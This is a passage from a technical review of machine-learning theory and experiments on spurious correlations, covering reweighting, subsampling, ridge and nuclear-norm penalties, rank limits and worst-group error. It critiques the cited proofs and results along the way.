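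The theorem's conditions are much stricter than the calculation suggests they need to be. The minority must make up at most one in 2,001 training examples and contain at least 100, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The number of noise features must also exceed a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify. The worst-group error is below a quarter when there are no noise features, the data is unlimited and each group has equal total weight.

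In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated the same spurious feature with and without noise features. Without noise features, the classifier learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the invariant one to fit the minority examples. With them, it memorised the minority examples and never made the shift. The researchers also claim to prove this contrast under weak conditions, requiring only a majority above 50.1% and, for n examples, a number of noise features much larger than log n. But the last step of their proof relies on the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires a minority below 10% and a number of noise features proportional to the number of minority examples, so the simulation is better evidence than the theorem.

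### Reweighting and subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues then varied the size of models trained on real images. They widened a neural network on the blond-hair task, and on the waterbird task they trained logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features computed from the images. They gave every group the same total weight in the loss, a standard remedy called reweighting.

| Task | Best worst-group error, small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all training data |
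|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can reduce the loss on data like the training data.

Without reweighting, model size had little effect on worst-group error, which was above 50% for blond hair and about 44% for waterbirds whether or not the model could fit all the training data. Extra features therefore raised worst-group error by undoing the benefit of reweighting. In a small model, the heavily weighted minority examples force the classifier to use the invariant features. A large model can memorise those examples instead, and reweighting, like oversampling, doesn't change its maximum-margin classifier.

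Subsampling, which discards majority examples at random until all the groups are the same size, does change the maximum-margin classifier. It leaves fewer examples that a classifier using the invariant feature would have to memorise, which corresponds to moving to the first row in the table of majority shares. On the blond-hair task, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Average error was about 11% for both. After subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

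Reweighting fails in a similar way when one class is rare and no feature is spurious. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) derives the error of the maximum-margin classifier when the number of features is very large and each class is a normal distribution around its own mean. The classifier does badly on the rare class because noise from the common classes' examples dominates the rare class's weight vector. Requiring a larger margin on the rare class or shifting the scores after training can correct this, but both methods need well-chosen settings, and neither was better in every case.

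### Any classifier that fits the training data

These results concern the maximum-margin classifier. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some problems, every training method that separates the training data by a non-zero margin also fails.

Wald and colleagues model the input for label y as normally distributed around y(μ_c + θμ_s), with variance σ² in every direction. The vector μ_c is the invariant signal, μ_s is a spurious signal at right angles to it, and θ is the strength of the spurious correlation in a given environment. The training data contain N₁ examples from an environment with θ = 1 and N₂ from another with a different θ, and the training method may use information about which environment each example came from. Wald and colleagues measure the robust error, the highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

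They set σ² to 1/d, so that a typical noise vector has length 1 whatever the number of features. Let κ be the smallest margin on any training example when w has length 1, and let r_c and r_s be the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. With N = N₁ + N₂, the result requires, up to constant factors:

- r_c² and r_s² are both below 1/N;
- r_s²/r_c² is at least 1 + √N₂/(N₁κ);
- d is at least N/(κ²N₁²r_c²).

Under these conditions, when the directions of μ_c and μ_s are drawn at random, any such classifier has a robust error of at least 50% with high probability.

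The mean margin on new data is w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s). If w·μ_s ≥ w·μ_c > 0, some θ between −1 and 0 makes this mean zero, which puts the classifier at chance. The proof therefore only has to show that w relies at least as much on μ_s as on μ_c.

The training data determine w only within the span of the training examples. Any component of w outside that span is chosen without information about μ_c and μ_s, so in a space with this many dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to both. We can therefore ignore this component and write w = Σ_i β_i y_i x_i, where β_i is the weight on training example i.

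The noise vectors are nearly at right angles and the shared signals are weak, so the margin of each training example comes mostly from its own β_i. Giving every example a margin of κ therefore requires the β_i in the first environment to add up to at least about N₁κ. Each of those examples also contains μ_s, so fitting them one by one builds up weight on the spurious direction. Because w has length 1, the β_i in the second environment can't add up to more than about √N₂. If θ is zero there, only the first environment contributes to w·μ_s, while both contribute to w·μ_c. This gives

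(w·μ_s)/(w·μ_c) ≥ (r_s²/r_c²) × N₁κ/(N₁κ + √N₂),

approximately. The condition on r_s²/r_c² makes the right-hand side at least 1.

With N₁ = 800 and N₂ = 100, the largest κ that the main theorem allows is 1/120. At that κ, the squared spurious signal must be about 2.5 times the squared invariant signal, again up to a constant. If κ is ten times smaller, it must be 16 times as large. These sample sizes also require θ in the second environment to be above about −0.04, so the theorem does not cover a second environment where the correlation clearly reverses. It covers every θ only when N₂ is smaller than N₁²κ²/288, which requires more than 300,000 examples in the first environment.

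In these problems, μ_c separates the training data with high probability, so a separating classifier need not be spurious. But many other classifiers separate the data with similar or larger margins, and the data don't contain enough information to pick out μ_c. Wald and colleagues show only that, for any sample sizes above 65 per environment, there are high-dimensional problems in which fitting the training data rules out robustness. Their theorem doesn't apply to every data set. In the four-point data of the previous section, for example, the maximum-margin classifier fits every example and ignores the spurious feature.

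### A two-stage method that avoids the failure

In the same problems, Wald and colleagues can learn a robust classifier if they don't require it to fit all the training data. They split each environment's examples in half. With the first half, they calculate the mean of yx in each environment, which gives two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. They then combine these into v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, using the second half to choose the numbers v₁ and v₂ that give the highest mean margin while keeping the mean score of positive examples the same in both environments.

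For example, if θ is 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second, then apart from noise w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + ½μ_s. The mean scores are equal only if the spurious parts cancel, so v₁ is −½ and v₂ is 1, which leaves ½μ_c. A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights could satisfy the condition by memorising its training examples, but the second stage can't, because it sets only two numbers and uses examples that weren't used to calculate w₁ and w₂.

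The robust error can be as low as desired if d is large enough, because with σ² = 1/d the same amount of noise is spread over more directions while the signals keep their length. The guarantee also requires known environments whose values of θ differ by more than 0.1, and enough examples from the smaller environment.

Wald and colleagues ran a simulation with 800 training examples from one environment and 100 from another. They compared the two-stage method with ERM and five methods designed to remove correlations that differ between environments. With few features, the five methods had higher robust accuracy than ERM. This advantage disappeared as the number of features grew and the five methods began to fit all the training data. The two-stage method remained robust and didn't fit all the training data.

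The test on waterbird images was less decisive. Wald and colleagues penalised classifiers for missing positive examples at different rates on the two backgrounds. For an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference in rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

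### When more data makes OOD accuracy worse

Wrong labels can also lead a classifier to memorise training examples. This doesn't always reduce accuracy on new data from the same distribution. For regression, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that some least-norm solutions that fit noisy labels exactly can still be close to optimal, which is called benign overfitting. The result doesn't cover test data from a different distribution.

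Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 neural networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. They corrupted labels with probability one half. Among networks that fitted all the labels, including the corrupted ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean or when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels. On images of coloured digits, the relationship also became negative once enough labels were wrong.

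In a simulation of a linear classifier with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, a larger training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. With clean labels, it raised both.

Comparing norms as before suggests why. Suppose the relevant feature equals the true label, 20% of the training labels are wrong, and each example has a noise vector of length 1 spread over 100,000 features. The maximum-margin classifier gives the relevant feature a weight of 0.6 and fits the rest by memorising the noise. With n training examples, its noise weights have a length of about 0.8√n, which is 14 for 300 examples and 44 for 3,000. On new data from the same distribution, the noise largely cancels, and the classifier is almost always right in both cases. But if the test data shift directly against the noise weights, a shift of length 0.043 is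 enough to cancel the score of 0.6 after training on 300 examples, and 0.014 is enough after 3,000.

The effect therefore depends on the direction of the shift. In the simulations, Sanyal and colleagues controlled the angle between the shift and the trained classifier's weights. The accuracies moved in opposite directions when the shift pointed within about 45° of directly against the weights, and together again as the angle approached 90°. In a space with so many features, a shift chosen independently of the classifier would nearly always be close to 90° from the weights. The simulations also used an ℓ1 penalty, while the paper's proof that wrong labels put weight on nuisance features concerns the least ℓ2 norm. The networks trained on satellite images are stronger evidence that the effect can occur without a shift aimed at the classifier, although half of all labels were corrupted, which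 is a large fraction.

### Conditions and outcomes

"Separable" in this table means that some linear classifier gets every training example right.

| Setting | Training data | Separable? | Features and examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, ℓ2 penalty | Infinite | Yes | More than 1/γ² spurious features per invariant one | OOD accuracy near zero with many invariant features and a sufficient penalty |
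| Ng, ℓ2 penalty, irrelevant features | Finite | Yes | Fewer examples than a multiple of d | High error in the worst case, even without a shift |
| Sagawa and colleagues, reweighted, no noise features | Infinite | No | Two features | Worst-group error below 25% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, maximum margin | Finite | Yes | Far more noise features than examples | Worst-group error of at least 67% if the minority is tiny and the invariant feature noisy |
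| Wald and colleagues, any classifier with a non-zero margin | Finite | Yes | Far more features than examples | Robust error of at least 50% if the spurious signal is strong enough |
| Wald and colleagues, two-stage method | Finite, known environments | Yes, but the method need not separate them | Far more features than examples | Robust error as low as desired |
| Sanyal and colleagues, wrong labels memorised | Finite | Yes | Enough nuisance features to fit the wrong labels | OOD accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, if the shift opposes the weights |

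## Does a stronger or a weaker penalty help?

The evidence supports both weaker and stronger penalties, partly because the studies use different models, objectives and tests. An ℓ2 penalty spreads weight over every feature that correlates with the label, which suggests that a weaker penalty is safer. But with little or no penalty, a classifier with enough noise features can memorise the minority examples instead of relying on the invariant features.

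### How much of a spurious correlation does ridge regression learn?

The most exact results concern ridge regression, where the label is a number and training minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) split each input into an invariant part c and a spurious part s. The label y is a linear function of c plus noise, and s predicts y only because it correlates with c.

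They measure reliance on s by combining the spurious part of one example with the invariant part of an unrelated one, for instance by pasting a truck over the boat in an image with a blue background. C is the covariance between the model's prediction for this composite and the label y of the example that supplied s. If the model ignores s, C is zero. For a linear model with weights w_s on the spurious part, C is the covariance of w_s·s with y.

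With unlimited data, the ridge weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw\*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and w\* contains the true weights. With n training examples and d features, both large, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to its unlimited-data value at a larger penalty τ, given by

τ = λ/(1 − D/n), where D = Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + τ)

and the μ_j are the eigenvalues of Σ. D is roughly the number of directions that the penalty leaves unshrunk. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and eigenvalues that stay away from zero and infinity.

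Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, C is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise, which is unrelated to s.

A case with two features shows what happens as λ grows. Let the invariant feature have variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and let the spurious feature have variance V and covariance k with the invariant one. Write S for V − k², the variance left in the spurious feature once we know the invariant one. Solving for the ridge weights gives

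w_c = (τ + S)/Q, w_s = kτ/Q and C = k²τ/Q, where Q = τ² + (1 + V)τ + S.

C is about k²τ/S for small τ, peaks at τ = √S, and then falls towards zero. If S is small, the spurious feature is nearly a copy of the invariant one, so even a weak penalty moves a lot of weight onto it. At a fixed S, a larger V also increases C.

With many features, S becomes a matrix called the Schur complement, which for normally distributed data is the covariance of s given c. Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper bound on C that is proportional to τ for small λ. The bound rises with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious covariance and falls as the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement rises. They interpret a large top eigenvalue as simplicity, since a background such as sea or sky makes many pixels vary together. Ridge regression shrinks high-variance directions least, so it favours such patterns.

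### The penalty with the lowest test loss

Bombari and Mondelli simulated 2,000 training examples with 400 invariant and 400 spurious features and a noise variance of 0.25. The label depended on only one invariant feature, whose spurious partner had V = 2 and S = 0.5. The values in the table come from applying the large-sample formulas to these settings. Both losses exclude the noise variance, and the OOD loss is for test data whose invariant and spurious parts are independent.

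| λ | w_s ÷ w_c | C | In-distribution loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The in-distribution loss is lowest at λ of about 0.11, where C is still rising. The OOD loss is lowest at about a third of that penalty. A little shrinkage lowers both losses because it reduces the error from label noise. But shrinkage also reduces the weight on the invariant feature, and the spurious feature compensates for this only while the correlation holds. At λ = 0.11, the gain from less noise has already disappeared on the OOD test.

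In the simulations too, the test loss was falling and C was rising at λ around 0.1. Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is increasing at the λ with the lowest in-distribution loss, provided that the invariant features are uncorrelated with equal variance and n is large enough relative to d. For the covariance in their simulation, their proof would require about 230,000 examples, although the conclusion already holds with 2,000.

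In the last row of the table, C falls because a very strong penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight keeps growing. A classifier's predictions depend only on this ratio, so the fall in C at large λ is not evidence that a strong penalty would make a classifier more robust.

Bombari and Mondelli also ran the regression on images. In one data set, the digits 0 and 1 were usually blue and red respectively, and the test colours were random. C kept rising until λ was about 10. (Their appendix implies that the usual colour appeared in about 93% of training images, a figure caption about 98%.)

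The other experiment used 10,000 small photographs of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as the invariant part and the border as the spurious part. Adding random noise to the border made its largest eigenvalue a smaller share of the total variance, and C fell, as the theory predicts. The in-distribution loss also rose. Treating the centre as invariant is a rough approximation, since a boat can extend beyond it.

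### Random features act like an extra penalty

The result for λ = 0 does not hold for models with far more parameters than examples. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer neural network on the same images and found substantial spurious correlations even with almost no penalty.

To explain this, they study a model that passes the input through p random non-linear features and trains only the weights on those features. When p is much larger than n, its predictions are close to those of ridge regression on the original inputs with the penalty

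λ̃ = (d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + dλ/(μ₁²p).

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the non-linear function and μ̃ measures the rest. The non-linear part contributes almost nothing to predictions on new inputs, but it gives each training example its own nearly independent component. This has the same effect as a ridge penalty, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix in the equations for the weights.

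The first term remains when λ is zero. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, it is about 0.04 for the tanh function, close to the second row of the table. The unpenalised model therefore learns some of the spurious correlation. With a nearly linear function, the term fell to about 0.004 and C was close to zero. The equivalence also holds for test inputs from a different distribution.

Adding random features shrinks only the second term, so once p is very large, adding more hardly changes the effective penalty. This mechanism is separate from memorising minority examples, which depends on a reweighted objective or a maximum-margin solution.

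### Shrinking a feature works only with a penalty

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, prove that multiplying a feature by ε is equivalent to raising the ℓ2 penalty on its weight from λ to λ/ε². The penalty discouraged use of the small animal coordinates in the cow and camel problem for the same reason. Without a penalty, training can offset the shrinking by enlarging the feature's weight, so the fitted model does not change.

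Their two-feature example shows this, with numbers chosen here for illustration. The invariant feature is the label plus noise with variance 0.36. The spurious feature has variance 1, and its correlation with the label is 0.8 in training and zero at test. The next table compares the spurious feature at full scale and at a tenth of it, with unlimited data. Weights are per unit of the original feature, so the columns can be compared.

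| λ | Spurious weight, full scale | Spurious weight, one tenth | OOD loss, full scale | OOD loss, one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The spurious weight is positive even at λ = 0 because the invariant feature is noisy. At full scale, a moderate penalty hardly changes the OOD loss. After shrinking, a penalty of 0.1 nearly removes the spurious feature and brings the loss close to 0.26, the lowest possible with the invariant feature alone. At λ = 10, the penalty suppresses both features, and shrinking barely changes the loss.

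Shrinking the wrong direction makes the classifier worse. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, the loss rises from 0.67 to 0.86 because the shrunken direction carries the only information about the label.

Their method trains an encoder so that a second network can't identify which environment an input came from, and this training determines which directions to shrink. On a benchmark of artificial graphs, the method raised OOD accuracy from 65.9% to 69.6%, averaged over three runs. When they varied the penalty on the final linear classifier, the gain was largest at the strongest penalty (3.8 points), disappeared at a moderate one, and returned at weak ones, where it reached 2.4 points. The identity doesn't predict this return, because a classifier with almost no penalty should be able to undo the shrinking. The encoder's training therefore probably changed more than the scale of a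 few directions.

### When stronger penalties help neural networks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential argument for strong penalties. The paper studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the training group where it is highest, instead of the average loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

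With the usual penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so both objectives were close to their minimum and group DRO had little left to improve. Later runs used a penalty 1,000 times stronger for the blond-hair task and 10,000 times stronger for waterbirds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Objective and penalty | Hair, average | Hair, worst group | Birds, average | Birds, worst group |
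|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual | 94.8 | 41.1 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| ERM, strong | 95.8 | 37.8 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, usual | 94.7 | 41.1 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong | 93.5 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

The same strong penalty that helped group DRO made ERM worse. When a network can't fit every example, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM fitted the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 36% for birds and 40% for hair. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy above 93%, and the penalty helped it generalise to new examples. Stopping training early had a similar effect. On a language task, a stronger ℓ2 penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy, but early stopping with group DRO raised it to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM stopped early.

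A penalty can also help under ERM if the spurious feature is rare. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern to a few training images of one class. One to three such images among 50,000 or more could be enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. A suitable ℓ2 penalty weakened the association but did not remove it completely. The penalty raised accuracy on test images containing the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

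The ridge formula suggests that the penalty suppresses rare patterns much more than common ones, whether or not they are spurious. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, the penalty multiplies its weight by v/(v + λ), where v is the feature's mean square. A pattern of size 1 that appears in 10 of 60,000 images has a mean square of 1/6,000, so at λ = 0.01 it keeps less than 2% of its unpenalised weight. A background of the same size that appears in half the images keeps 98%.

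A third kind of evidence concerns consistency. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also checks that the brackets nest properly.

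Weight decay, the usual form of ℓ2 penalty in neural networks, made the models' OOD behaviour more consistent. It also eliminated a cruder rule, based only on the first bracket, that some one-layer models applied to OOD strings. But it favoured the counting rule in models with one or three layers and the nesting rule in those with two. A model can therefore behave consistently without having learned the intended rule. This test also involved a choice between rules rather than many weak correlations.

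A uniform penalty also makes it harder to learn from the invariant features. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) describe an older method that penalises a model's sensitivity to input features that people have marked as irrelevant. They argue that the method needs heavy weight regularisation to work in neural networks, and that this regularisation also hampers learning from the relevant features. In a linear model, sensitivity to a feature is its weight, so the method amounts to an extra ridge penalty on the marked features and needs no general increase in λ.

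### When the best penalty is negative

The ridge formula can still give a solution when λ is slightly negative, but the penalty then enlarges some weights instead of shrinking them. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) works out when such a penalty gives the lowest squared error on shifted test data, in the limit of many features and examples.

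They distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not. Bombari and Mondelli's simulation is an example, since only the correlation between c and s changes. For this kind of shift, the best λ is always positive when there are more examples than features, which agrees with the optimum of 0.035 in the table. When there are more features than examples, the best λ can be negative, even if the training features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This can happen when the test inputs vary most in the directions that matter most for the label, under a condition that also involves the noise. With more features than examples, τ is positive even at λ = 0, so the unpenalised solution already shrinks the weights, and a negative λ can cancel part of that shrinkage.

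Under regression shift, where the relation between inputs and label changes, the best λ can be negative even with more examples than features. Suppose there is one feature with variance 1, a true training weight of 1 and unlimited data, so the ridge weight is 1/(1 + λ). If the true test weight is 1.5, the best λ is −1/3. If the true test weight is 0.5, the best λ is 1. A model with both invariant and spurious features may need a larger weight on one and a smaller weight on the other, which a single λ can't provide.

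Patil and colleagues also prove that the OOD error can't rise as the number of examples per feature grows if λ is always set to its best value for the shifted test distribution, though it can rise if λ is badly chosen. The guarantee applies to squared error, and finding the best λ requires information about the test distribution.

### Why in-distribution validation can choose the wrong λ

Practitioners usually choose λ by performance on held-out data from the training distribution. The spurious correlation still holds in those data, so using it improves a model's score. In the ridge simulation, this procedure would give λ = 0.11 instead of 0.035 and lose all the OOD benefit of the penalty.

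Choosing the penalty by average accuracy can also lead to one that is too weak. For group DRO on the blond-hair task, this method would reject the strong penalty, which lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points but more than doubled worst-group accuracy. With ERM on the same task, it would favour the strong penalty, which raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points.

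Validation accuracy may not distinguish between penalties. In Shi and colleagues' model, for example, in-distribution accuracy is nearly 100% at penalties that give very different OOD accuracies.

Choosing λ by worst-group accuracy, or by accuracy on data with different correlations, avoids rewarding reliance on the spurious feature. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, using group labels for validation raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on the hair task by about 15 points, although the labels also guided other choices, such as when to stop training. This approach requires knowing which correlation is likely to change. Better validation also can't fix the problem if the classifier gives too much weight to spurious features at every λ on the path, because it can only select the best of those classifiers.

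## Does limiting the rank of the features prevent the failure?

An ℓ2 penalty of any strength leaves some weight on every feature that correlates with the label. Limiting the number of features forces the classifier to drop some of them, which helps if it drops the spurious ones first. Shi and colleagues prove that it does, in the same model where the ℓ2-penalised classifier fails.

### The rank-limited classifier

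The rank-limited classifier minimises the average logistic loss, with no ℓ2 penalty, over all weight vectors with at most B non-zero weights, where B is between 1 and r. Each weight multiplies one feature, and the features are independent given the label, so the number of non-zero weights equals the rank of the weighted features in any large enough batch of data.

According to Lemma 2 of the paper, an optimal rank-limited classifier has exactly B non-zero weights, all on invariant features. These features always have the right sign, so the classifier's OOD accuracy is 100% (Proposition 3), compared with at most exp(−r/10) for the ℓ2-penalised one.

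The proof starts with a spurious feature that has weight θ. At most B − 1 other weights are non-zero, and B − 1 is less than r, so at least one invariant feature has zero weight. The proof then sets the spurious weight to zero and gives that invariant feature the weight |θ|.

Before the swap, the spurious feature added θz_j to the margin, which is at most |θ||z_j|. In this model, |z_j| is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the sign of z_j, so |θ||z_j| has the same distribution as the invariant feature's new contribution. The swap turns every negative contribution into a positive one of the same typical size, which lowers the average loss. This improvement is always available, so a classifier that uses a spurious feature can't be optimal.

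### Is the comparison fair?

Proposition 3 compares a rank-limited classifier that has no ℓ2 penalty with an ℓ2-penalised classifier that has no rank limit. In this model, removing the penalty would be enough, because the penalised classifier also stops relying on spurious features as λ tends to zero. Proposition 3 therefore doesn't show that the rank limit makes the difference.

Lemma 2 also has a gap. Because the data are separable, the unpenalised loss has no minimum, with or without a rank limit, so the optimal classifier the lemma describes does not exist.

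We can fix both problems by keeping the ℓ2 penalty and adding the rank limit. The penalised loss has a minimum for every positive λ. The swap moves a weight without changing its size, so it leaves the penalty unchanged and still lowers the loss. The classifier also uses all B places, because putting a little weight on an unused invariant feature always lowers the penalised loss. Its OOD accuracy is therefore 100% at every λ. In the earlier example with r = 100, 625 spurious features and λ = 1, adding a limit of 100 features raises the accuracy from almost zero to 100%.

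However, this problem is easy for a rank limit because each invariant feature is a perfect classifier. Even B = 1 succeeds, as would keeping only the feature with the highest mean of z_j.

The lemma also assumes unlimited data. At γ = 0.4, each spurious feature has the right sign 90% of the time, so in a training set of 20 examples, about 76 of the 625 spurious features would have the right sign every time. Nothing in the sample would distinguish these from invariant features, and the rank-limited classifier could keep any of them. With 100 examples, the expected number of such features is below 0.02.

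### When the limit is too high or too low

In practice, r is unknown. If B is larger than r and we keep the ℓ2 penalty, the swapping argument shows that the classifier uses all r invariant features before any spurious one. It then also uses B − r spurious features, because each slightly lowers the training loss. The result is the same as training the ℓ2-penalised classifier on data with only B − r spurious features.

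The earlier results for a strong penalty therefore apply, with B − r as the number of spurious features. The mean test margin is positive as long as B is less than r(1 + 1/(4γ²)). For r = 100 and γ = 0.4, the margin reaches zero at about B = 256. At γ = 0.05, the limit B could be about 100 times r before accuracy fell to 50%. A loose limit is therefore safest when each spurious feature is weak.

A limit that is too low does no harm in this model, but it does when the invariant features are noisy. Suppose that an invariant feature has the same kind of distribution as a spurious one, with mean 0.3 in both training and test data, so that its sign is right 80% of the time. If the spurious features are weaker than that, the swap still lowers the loss and the classifier still keeps only invariant features. But one feature alone now gives 80% accuracy, five give about 90%, and twenty give more than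 99%. (These data are not separable, so the unpenalised loss has a minimum and the gap in Lemma 2 disappears.)

The outcome is worse if a spurious feature is stronger than the invariant ones. In the next example, there are 20 invariant features with mean 0.3 and one spurious feature with mean 0.4 in training and −0.4 at test. Any classifier that leaves out the spurious feature can now lower its loss by swapping it in for an invariant one. The next table gives the accuracy after the reversal with a strong ℓ2 penalty and different limits on the rank.

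| Limit B | Features kept | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The spurious feature | 10% |
| 5 | The spurious feature and 4 invariant ones | about 73% |
| 10 | The spurious feature and 9 invariant ones | about 91% |
| 21 | All | about 99% |

The ordinary ℓ2-penalised classifier, in the last row, is the most accurate, and every reduction in rank lowers accuracy. Shi and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it depends on their stated assumption that spurious features correlate less with the label than invariant ones do. A training set alone can't confirm that assumption, because we don't know which features are invariant.

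### From counting features to a nuclear norm

Searching for the best set of B features is impractical in a neural network because the features change during training. At each training step, the network turns a batch of images into a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. Shi and colleagues instead penalise the nuclear norm of this matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. They add λ times the norm to the loss, which takes two extra lines of code and needs no labels for environments or groups.

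For matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the closest convex function that never exceeds the rank. It is therefore a common substitute for rank, but it can behave quite differently from the count of non-zero weights in Lemma 2. In the linear model, each column of the feature matrix is one feature multiplied by its weight. If the columns are at right angles and equally long before weighting, the nuclear norm is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so it acts as an ℓ1 penalty.

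If the columns are copies of one another, the matrix has rank one however many copies have non-zero weights. Its nuclear norm is then proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the weights. A single feature with weight 1 produces the same score as 100 copies with weight 0.01 each, but the copies incur a tenth of the penalty. Using a background that affects many features in the same way could therefore incur a smaller penalty than using a shape that affects only a few. Lemma 2 excludes this case by assuming that the features are independent given the label.

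Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature halves the nuclear norm but leaves the rank unchanged, and doubling the final linear layer's weights then keeps the predictions the same. Training can therefore lower the nuclear norm without reducing the rank. The theorem rules this out by fixing the final layer, but the practical method trains that layer and adds no penalty to it. Any effect on the number of features then depends on other restraints, such as the starting weights, the length of training or a separate weight penalty.

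The theory also assumes that a batch has more examples than features. In the experiments, the default batch size was 32 and the network produced 2,048 features. The rank of a matrix can't exceed its number of rows, so the batch matrix had a rank of at most 32 even without a penalty.

### Results with the nuclear-norm penalty

Shi and colleagues first tested the method in 2023 on their simulation with one invariant and one spurious feature. After the reversal, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 76% for ERM. The OOD error is 0.35b, where b is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the invariant one and is no more than 1. The penalty therefore reduced b from about 0.69 to 0.17, whereas a limit of one feature would have reduced it to zero.

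The paper describes both classifiers as nearly perfect on data like the training data, but b = 0.69 implies an accuracy of about 90% there. The ERM result also depends on when training stopped, because the invariant feature separates the data and so the weights never converge.

The larger test used DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data. Each of its data sets contains several "domains", such as photographs and sketches, or images from cameras at different sites. Shi and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains and averaged the results of three runs. They also added the penalty to SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

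| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM with penalty | 78.3 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 49.6 | 43.4 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with penalty | 79.8 | 88.5 | 71.3 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 67.8 |

The largest gain over ERM was on Terra Incognita, the wildlife pictures collected by Beery and colleagues, where accuracy rose at all four camera sites. On PACS, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on paintings but fell slightly on the other three domains. Adding the penalty to Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, also raised accuracy, by 3.1 points on DomainNet and 0.1 on VLCS.

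The averages consistently favour the penalty, which is good evidence that it helps a little. The size of the gains is less certain, because the ERM and SWAD results come from earlier papers rather than new runs with the same tuning. On Terra Incognita, the standard error of the ERM result is 1.8 points, about half the gain.

The penalty isn't clearly better than the alternatives either. One alternative, MIRO, keeps the network's features close to those it had before fine-tuning. The main text compares the penalty with other additions to SWAD on three of the data sets, where it leads MIRO by 71.8% to 71.7%. Across all five data sets, reported in the appendix, MIRO leads by 68.1% to 67.8%.

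None of these data sets deliberately reverses a spurious correlation, so the results say little about the collapse below chance that the theorem describes.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

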